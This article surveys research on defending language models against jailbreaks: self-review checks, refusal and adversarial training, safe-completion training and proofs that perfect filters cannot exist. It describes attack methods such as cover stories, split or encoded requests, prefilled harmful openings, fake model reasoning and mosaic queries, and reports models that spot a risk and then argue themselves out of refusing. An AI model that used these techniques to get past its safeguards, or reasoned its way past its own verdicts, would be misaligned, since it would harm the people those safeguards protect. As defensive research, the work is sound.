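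Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the checking instruction. The direct version has the model quote any part of the prompt that breaks its rules. The intent version has it sum up in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge that summary. They tested both versions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against ten kinds of jailbreak, including 1,000 prompts that people had shared online and 315 harmful questions in Bengali. With the better instruction for each model, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 65.5% to 23.6% on GPT-3.5 and from about 32% to 5% on GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced these models too.

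Ding and colleagues proposed SAGE in 2025. It has the model judge a request, then answer in light of that judgement, and needs no retraining. In their tests on six models, SAGE had the best average result of the defences compared. It also kept nearly all of the models' ordinary helpfulness, whereas LLM Self Defense somewhat lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The designs also differ in what acts on the verdict. In the bakery, in Self-Guard and in SelfDefend, a program outside the model acts on it, and the model can't override that program. In SAGE, the verdict is text in the model's context, and the model still has to act on it.

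### Recognising a jailbreak without refusing it

SAGE grew out of a test in which Ding and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 jailbreak prompts. When they asked the model to judge the prompts, it identified 84% as jailbreaks, but when they simply sent it the prompts, it withstood only 8%. It therefore answered at least 76% of the prompts even though it could recognise them as jailbreaks.

*HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction in the activations (a weighted combination of the model's internal values) tracks whether a request is harmful, and a different direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse. How closely the two directions align varies from layer to layer. The paper's hypothesis is that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If that is right, a review question may work because it draws on the harm signal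 directly.

The 84% does not show how many attacks a reviewer could stop without also blocking harmless prompts. The test contained no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues' experiments, which include 805 harmless everyday instructions, show that whether a model can recognise more jailbreaks than it refuses depends on the model and on how the question is worded. With the direct instruction, GPT-4's checking copy caught about 93% of jailbreaks on average and passed 96.8% of the everyday instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5's checking copy missed 88% of jailbreaks on average, while plain GPT-3.5 gave in to 65.5%. Switching to the intent instruction reduced the checking copy's misses to 32%.

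The comparison is also biased in the judge's favour. Jailbreak prompts circulate because people found that they get answers, and nobody had chosen these ones to fool a judge. An attacker who knows about the review will look for prompts that get past both the model's refusals and the review. Wang and colleagues' scoring adds to the bias, because for most of the attacks they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests that this method can badly overstate how often a model complied.

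A correct judgement also doesn't guarantee a refusal when the model is left to act on it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It found that in 93.7% of the safety failures of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, the model had explicitly identified the risk and then argued itself out of that judgement. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that how often open models correctly described a harm and then gave guidance anyway varied by subject, from 4% of cases for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. SAGE is more exposed to this problem than designs in which a program enforces the verdict, because a program can't reconsider it.

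### Where self-review breaks down

Suppose a model answers 33% of the prompts in some attack, and a reviewer misses 11% of them. If the two failures were unrelated, 3.6% of the prompts (0.33 × 0.11) would get through. The table applies this calculation to Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 guarded by a copy of itself given the direct instruction.

| Kind of jailbreak | GPT-4 alone gave in | Checking copy missed | Got past both | Expected if failures were unrelated |
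|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model revises the prompt after each failure (PAIR) | 33% | 11% | 10% | 3.6% |
| The same, with a more systematic search (TAP) | 31% | 10% | 8% | 3.1% |
| Request split up and reworded (DrAttack) | 74% | 5% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Request replaced by hints (Puzzler) | 90% | 27% | 26% | 24.3% |
| Harmful questions in Bengali (MultiJail) | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

On the first two attacks, GPT-4 also answered nearly every prompt that the reviewing copy missed, so the review stopped far fewer prompts than the separate failure rates would suggest. On the Bengali questions, the failures were almost unrelated. The reviewing copy was worse at spotting those questions than GPT-4 was at withstanding them, but the pair still did much better than either alone. Each of the first four rows covers only 100 prompts, though the pattern in the first two makes sense. Those attacks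 use fluent, plausible English, and a cover story that gets past GPT-4 often gets past the reviewing copy too.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found many more such cases on newer models. It counted harmful requests in persuasive wording that the model answered and that neither a monitor reading the model's activations nor the separate classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged. There were 366 for Llama-3-8B, 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. In one case, the user presented a question about fraud as fraud prevention, and Gemma began to explain how people fabricate invoices.

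One remedy is to ask the reviewer more than one question. Wang and colleagues also trained two small checking models, one for each version of the instruction, and tried blocking a prompt if either flagged it. This cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 to 12%, compared with 15% and 19% when each checker was used alone. The share of everyday instructions that got an answer dropped slightly, to 94.5%. Self-review may not be enough for very small models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other lightweight defences on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts that build up a chain of reasoning consistently got past them.

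Code words explained only in the prompt can fool a reviewer that is given only the answer, just as they can fool a separate output filter. Giving the reviewer the prompt as well, as with an exchange classifier, exposes it again to the attacker's persuasive wording, which the fresh context was meant to prevent.

Wang and colleagues' intent instruction is one way to address this difficulty, as it has the model restate the request in plain words before judging it. The benefit was clearest with the small trained checkers. On the attack that splits up and rewords a request, the checker trained with the direct instruction missed 71% of the prompts aimed at GPT-4, while the one trained with the intent instruction missed 18%.

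There is slight evidence that strong reviewers can handle the extra context. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for planted errors in code and documents, with and without the original request. Hiding the request raised F1, which combines errors caught and false alarms avoided, by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker outside reviewers, but made practically no difference for the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the requests were innocent, so none was written to persuade the reviewer.

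Harm spread over several answers is harder to deal with. If a customer draws out the cake recipe one innocent question at a time, a reviewer would rightly pass each answer. The service could have the reviewer read the whole conversation after each answer, but the amount of reading grows quickly. For ten answers of equal length, reviewing each one alone means reading ten answers' worth of text, while rereading everything so far each time means reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. Storing earlier computations would save much of this work, but the reviewer would then have to stay in one long conversation instead of starting a fresh one for each review. A patient user could still get around the reviewer by opening a new chat for every question, since it reads only one conversation at a time.

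Review also adds delay. LLM Self Defense can't start until the answer is complete, so the user waits for the answer to be written and then for it to be checked. SelfDefend avoids most of the wait by checking the prompt while the answer is being written, and its checker usually has to produce only the word "No". In three of the four combinations of model and instruction, more than 95% of everyday prompts had no extra delay. But SelfDefend never checks the answer, so a harmless-looking question that draws out a harmful reply gets through. A developer who wants the answer checked has to accept the delay or review the answer in pieces. Bayoumi and colleagues accept the delay and use an answer review as the last layer behind their hardened prompts.

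The other ongoing drawback is false refusals. With the direct instruction, SelfDefend reduced the share of everyday requests that GPT-4 answered from 97.3% to 94.6%. The intent instruction hardly reduced it. A drop of 2.7 percentage points is tolerable for a research prototype, but it is more than five times the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues allowed their classifiers to cause in ordinary conversations.

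### The same model or a different one

One way to address shared blind spots is to have a different model review the answer. Whether this helps depends partly on why a model reviews its own answers leniently. It may do so because it is still in the conversation where it produced the answer, or because the reviewer and the writer have the same training. Having the same model review the answer in a new conversation removes only the first cause.

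Models rate outputs as safer and more correct when the outputs appear as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of the same outputs when they appeared in the model's own earlier turn and when they appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In a few cases the difference was very large. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in its own turn. In one code-review test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that it had written under the influence of hidden malicious instructions.

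Telling the model that it wrote the text barely changed its ratings. In a new context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt credited the text to the same model, another model or nobody. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help either. The simple remedy is to move the text into a new conversation, as LLM Self Defense did in 2023. The finding counts against designs like Self-Guard that collect the verdict inside the original answer, although Khullar and colleagues did not test models trained specially for self-review.

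A developer who tests a reviewer only on stored answers from elsewhere could easily miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. This was 0.99 when the rating was done in a new context, but 0.89 when a model wrote and rated a patch in the same response. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in that same format, the figure was 0.99 again.

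Song found much less benefit from a fresh context. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. When the same model reviewed them in a new session, its F1 was 28.6, against 27.1 in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. Finding a subtle mistake is a different task from rating an obvious danger, and the setting can make little difference when the reviewer misses most errors in both. The records for the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, which makes those results harder to trust. Khullar and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to jailbreaks, though none of their models faced an adversarial user.

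Some evidence also supports the second cause, leniency from shared training. *RADAR* (2025) reports that a judge from the same model family as the writer is significantly less likely to label an answer unsafe than a judge from another family. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) asked models whether replies to harmful requests were refusals. Two small models, SmolLM2 and GLM-4, counted nearly all of their own family's replies as refusals, including some that GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 was the reference because its labels closely matched a human's, but the human had labelled replies to only ten prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared self-judging with cross-judging among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 in actual jailbreak attempts, but its 15 conversations are too few to settle whether stronger models also judge their own answers more leniently.

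Using a different model as the reviewer does not help if that model judges poorly. In Phute and colleagues' test, Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, four times the share of its own harmless answers that it flagged, while GPT-3.5 judged both sets almost perfectly. Song's results on current models are consistent with this. One review by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, did not differ significantly from one fresh review by Claude, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

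One fresh review by Claude and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The two models tended to find different errors. Of all the errors that either found, both found 41.2%, compared with 52.2% for repeated reviews by one model. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from the outside model being a better reviewer.

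Even two good reviewers from different companies will miss some of the same attacks. Wang and colleagues' small checkers were Llama models guarding GPT-4, and of the 17 PAIR prompts that the direct version missed, 15 also got past GPT-4. The checkers had learned from GPT-4's verdicts, which may partly explain the overlap. But Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The mistakes of larger, more accurate models coincided more often.

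## Training a model to recognise jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak that gets past every filter and reviewer still fails if the model refuses to answer, so developers train models to refuse forbidden requests even when users disguise them. *Break the Breakout* (Kim and Cho, 2025) gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. In its tests of 619 jailbreak prompts on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained for safety, and 74.1% and 79.7% of the time on Starling and Zephyr, whose developers had concentrated on performance. All three models are old, and they differ in more than their safety training. Llama also scored lowest on a general test of conversation, and Kim and Cho argue that safety training often makes a model somewhat less helpful.

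### From example refusals to rounds of attack

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. The developer pairs forbidden requests with good refusals and adjusts the model's parameters to make those refusals more probable. If the bakery trained its own chatbot, one example might pair "What goes into the lemon cake?" with a polite reply that the recipe is secret.

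Next, the chatbot learns from comparisons. It writes several replies to the same request, and people or another model mark the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores replies, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies.

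Testers then attack the trained chatbot. Suppose one of them gets the recipe by asking for a bedtime story about a baker. The developer adds that request and variations on it to the training data, each paired with a refusal. To keep the chatbot from refusing all stories, the developer also adds similar but harmless requests, such as one for a story about a baker who drops a cake, and pairs each with the story the user wanted. The developer then retrains the chatbot, and the testers attack it again.

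This cycle is a form of adversarial training, whose goal can be written as

min_θ { E[ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ; a(x), r) ] + λ · E[ L(θ; x′, y′) ] }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a forbidden request and r for a refusal. A is a set of attacks, and a(x) is the request after attack a has rewritten it. The loss L is −log of the probability the model assigns to the desired reply, and E is an average over the training data. The inner maximum picks the attack in the set that works best against the current model. The outer minimum then changes the parameters to make a refusal more likely under that attack. The last term trains the model to keep giving proper answers y′ to harmless requests x′, and λ sets its weight.

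Suppose the chatbot refuses with probability 0.9 when the recipe request comes in French and 0.6 when it comes inside a story. The losses are about 0.1 and 0.5, so training focuses on the stories. If a user writes the request in code, the chatbot refuses with probability 0.05, which would be a loss of about 3. But if A doesn't include coded requests, training doesn't count that loss. Learning to refuse the stories may also help the chatbot refuse coded requests, but the objective doesn't require it.

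An attack can be any text, so a developer can't try them all, and in practice the worst case is the strongest attack that anyone has found. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes automating the search with a model of the same name, which learned to attack by playing against a group of defending models. Its training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side's task became harder as the other improved. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in material that GPT-5.1 was processing, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

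OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red's prompt injections, including direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities. The test used new scenarios but the same attacker that had supplied the training data, so the figure mainly measures protection against attacks within A.

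### Reasoning about a written policy

A model that learns only from examples has to infer the developer's rules from them. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which instead teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each training request, the developer puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Their reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce that reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows,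 with a reward model that also has access to the policy. People don't have to write any of the reasoning or answers. In use, the model recalls the policy from training, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy each time.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded question about taking payments that the police can't trace. In its written reasoning, o1, an early model with this training, decodes the question, recognises the trick and works through the policy on helping with crime, then refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

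A model can reason about safety and still give an unsafe answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, tended to identify a risk and then produce reasons not to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for the cause inside several reasoning models with partial safety training. A probe detected a strong refusal signal through most of the reasoning, then a sharp drop at the fixed tokens that end it, just before the answer. The paper traces the drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier text.

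*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites work on easy reasoning problems in which researchers could often read the final answer from the model's activations at the first tokens. This suggests that the later reasoning partly rationalises a decision already made. If refusals work the same way, long deliberation adds less protection than the written reasoning implies.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

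Deliberative alignment at first still had the model choose between answering and refusing, based largely on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for technical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly blunter version asked for the same details. A jailbreak that supplies an innocent purpose exploits this reliance on apparent intent.

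Their alternative is safe completion, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The model learns to give as much help as the policy allows, which may mean a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match, and the test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how thieves steal cars, but it refuses even a general question from a user who says they intend to do harm.

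Training follows the steps of deliberative alignment up to the reinforcement learning, where the reward for each answer becomes

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a serious violation, with values in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, counts useful warnings and alternatives as well as direct answers. The scores below are invented.

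| Reply to a question about how thieves steal cars | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with some usable detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Because the scores are multiplied, the most useful instructions earn nothing if they are dangerous, and a bare refusal earns very little.

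To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues compared it with refusal training in two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to o4-mini. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers when the user's intent was unclear. The two did about equally well on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version failed slightly more often on malicious requests about crime. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

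On malicious prompts, the automated helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice or good alternatives 2 or 3. The evidence on severity is more interesting for jailbreaks, because an attacker who succeeds against a model with milder failures may get less out of it. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures.

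Under safe completion, several permitted overviews can together reveal more than the developer would give in one answer, as with the bakery's recipe. The test prompts also came from ordinary use, so they were easier to handle than a determined attacker's would be.

OpenAI has since moved further from fixed rules towards judgement. In October 2026 it restructured its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour, around five values that include minimising harm and being honest. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and says OpenAI is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. A model that had learned the reason for a rule might apply it to a request disguised in a way that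 never appeared in its training data. For now this is a hope about how training will generalise.

### Why trained refusals still fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of failure that researchers still cite. The first is "competing objectives". A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

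Wei and colleagues designed attacks around competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, among other models. The attacks got on-topic answers to all 32 requests in a set based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, though the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate. The best evidence for competing objectives came from an attack that added rules about wording that made a refusal hard to write. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage an apology, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers. The requests were the same, so the harmless-looking rules must have made the difference. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct. Encoded requests often worked, but the researchers could not see the companies' training data, so they could only infer that it lacked such examples.

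Later training partly addresses both causes. A reasoning model can decode a request into plain words, which its policy covers, before deciding what to do. Safe-completion training does not reward an answer that is helpful but clearly unsafe, although the model still tends to continue text, as it learned to in pretraining. Gaps in coverage also remain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model withstands individually can succeed when combined.

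Another explanation concerns where in the answer the refusal happens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. If h is a harmful answer to request x, and h_1 is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1)

Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9. The whole harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But if anything causes the answer to begin with h_1, the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. Training can lower the first factor and leave the second almost unchanged.

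Qi and colleagues found signs that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. They took the version of Llama 2 that Meta had not trained for safety and started each of its answers with a short apology and the words "but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The two versions' next-token probabilities along harmful answers also differed mostly in the first few positions.

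This may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from the same safety-trained model just by asking 100 times. Each new sample is another chance for the answer to begin without a refusal.

Refusal training is likely to teach a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

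Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 training examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and half the time they left it out. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its helpfulness. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
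|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gibberish string found by Zou's program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But half of the gibberish-string attacks that had worked before still worked, so shallow refusals are probably not the only reason those attacks succeed.

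The same paper also covers attacks that retrain the model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned it with a method that kept its behaviour on the first five tokens of its answers close to the original, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

More recent work tries to spread safety training through the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports that its method suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it answers or refuses, and finds that the effect of training spreads across that assessment. But *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to language models' more general tendency to continue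 in line with what they have already written, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening words.

Other research examines how models identify who wrote the text they are reading. Chat systems tag each part of a conversation as the developer's instructions, the user's message, a document or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify the speaker largely by style, even when the tags contradict it. They tested an attack that adds a passage to the user's message imitating the model's private reasoning and concluding that the request is acceptable. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with plain requests and standard jailbreaks no more than 4% of the time. The imitation reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open models, and 17% to 52% of the time on three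 GPT-5 models, despite their safe-completion training.

The success rate depended far more on style than on the quality of the argument. Imitations that justified the answer by the colour of the user's shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model reworded the passages, keeping the argument but removing phrases typical of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

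To see whether this reflected something inside the models, Ye and colleagues trained probes on identical web text placed inside different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening, one probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and this didn't change when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's words. Across 626 attempted jailbreaks, 9% succeeded when the imitation scored lowest on the probe for reasoning and 90% when it scored highest. Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal evidence doesn't extend to GPT-5.

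An early version of GPT-Red found the same kind of attack. OpenAI reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after adversarial training. Ye and colleagues would expect such an improvement, but they argue that such training teaches a model to recognise familiar attacks without correcting its perception of who is speaking. It could also make the model distrust its own reasoning, which looks to it like the attacks. The success rate could fall whether the training corrected the model's perception or only taught it to recognise the attack. Running the probes on a model before and after the training would be a better test.

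### Tests of the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) partly answers whether adversarial training works beyond the attacks in A. OpenAI turned off the classifiers that normally surround the model and tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates and attributes them to its robustness training.

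For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. The attacking models that produced the system card's fixed set were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which makes those models look worse. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. That test counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is demanding because a model with a 91.5% chance of withstanding each of ten independent attempts would withstand all ten only 41% of the time.

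Astra's training also lets OpenAI vary how readily the model refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can apply a stricter boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk, covering more requests that have both good and bad uses. This resembles lowering a filter's threshold for only those users.

The gains from refusal training don't always carry over from one version to the next. In tests in December 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant withstood fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.1 Instant. Grading errors explained some of the difference, but some was a real decline on requests about illicit behaviour.

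SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found a larger lapse in October 2026 when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help with evading screening. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused them, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

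## What theory says about the limits of filtering

In SecureBio's test, the full production safeguards held when the model's own refusals failed. However, several papers prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect filter, which would block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one, cannot exist. Developers can still get much of what they need from an imperfect filter if exploiting its mistakes takes so much time, money or skill that most attackers give up or gain little.

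### Deciding what a text means

One argument in Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues' *LLM Censorship* (2023) applies Rice's theorem to the computer programs that chatbots can write. The theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave harmfully and others do not, so no filter can catch every harmful program and pass every harmless one.

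Suppose a chatbot writes a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. The program is harmful only if the calculation ends. A perfect filter would have to tell whether a given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no such procedure exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. Checking for banned words is easy, so a filter can perfectly enforce the bakery's ban on the word "cake", but it would still let through a lemon sponge recipe that doesn't contain the word.

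Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible answers. In principle, a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter, though nobody could write it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers for this reason. The theorem is also about programs, and most forbidden answers aren't programs. Amer and colleagues extend the result to harmful instructions, but only by assuming a reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

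They also show that perfect enforcement is possible when the harm is a specific action. A monitor that sees each of a program's actions in advance can block a file deletion without predicting what the rest of the program will do. This is useful for AI agents, but not when the harm is what a person learns from the text.

### Codes and fragments

Glukhov and colleagues make another argument, which applies to answers of limited length. Suppose a customer has taught the bakery's chatbot a code in which "We open at nine" means "Use six lemons". A filter that reads only the answer can't tell whether it is about opening hours or the recipe. The customer might have used any code, so any permitted answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. If the policy forbids anything, a filter that must never pass a disguised forbidden answer therefore has to block everything.

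The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter doesn't know which code is in use. The second assumption fails for an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, if the code is in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't cover such checks.

Such checks remain vulnerable to what the paper calls mosaic prompts, in which a user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. But the attacker needs to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

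In the most extreme case, a chatbot that can give only two answers leaks a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character recipe would take 8,000 answers. The filter is imperfect, but limiting the number of questions would make it very hard to get around.

Splitting a question into a handful of parts takes much less effort. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had small models split forbidden biology and chemistry questions and send the parts to a larger model guarded by Llama Guard 3. They measured how much the replies raised the small model's confidence in the correct answer. On the biology questions, splitting yielded about twice as much information as PAIR, the attack that revises a prompt after each failure. Splitting also set off the guard less often.

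The same paper proves that a developer can limit this leakage, at a price. If each conversation leaks at most ε and the answers are suitably independent, k conversations leak at most kε. One way to enforce the limit is to withhold answers at random. If the worst possible answer would leak an amount L, the chatbot gives its real answer with probability

t = min(ε/L, 1)

Suppose the developer allows a total leak of 1 unit over 20 conversations, so ε is 0.05, and the worst answer would leak 0.5 units. Then t is 0.1, and honest users also get only one answer in ten wherever the developer applies this rule.

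### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters run much faster than the model they guard, to save money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones.

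The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to open, however many computers share the work. In the best-known design, from 1996, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

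With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If r is 2 and t is 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker's work stays small while the solver's grows in proportion to t.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The puzzle looks like random numbers, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a program makes when it generates an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and answers the request. A fast filter that could spot such prompts could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, which the proof assumes is impossible.

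The proof requires a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues concede may seem contrived. The theorem shows that no fast outside filter works for every possible model, a weaker claim than Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). A filter might still work well for a particular model that doesn't search for such puzzles.

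Weaknesses that look artificial sometimes turn out to be real. The researchers cite one in Ethereum's smart contracts that seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Quanta Magazine also describes a later study that got forbidden requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by encoding them in a much simpler puzzle, which the models could decode but the filters could not.

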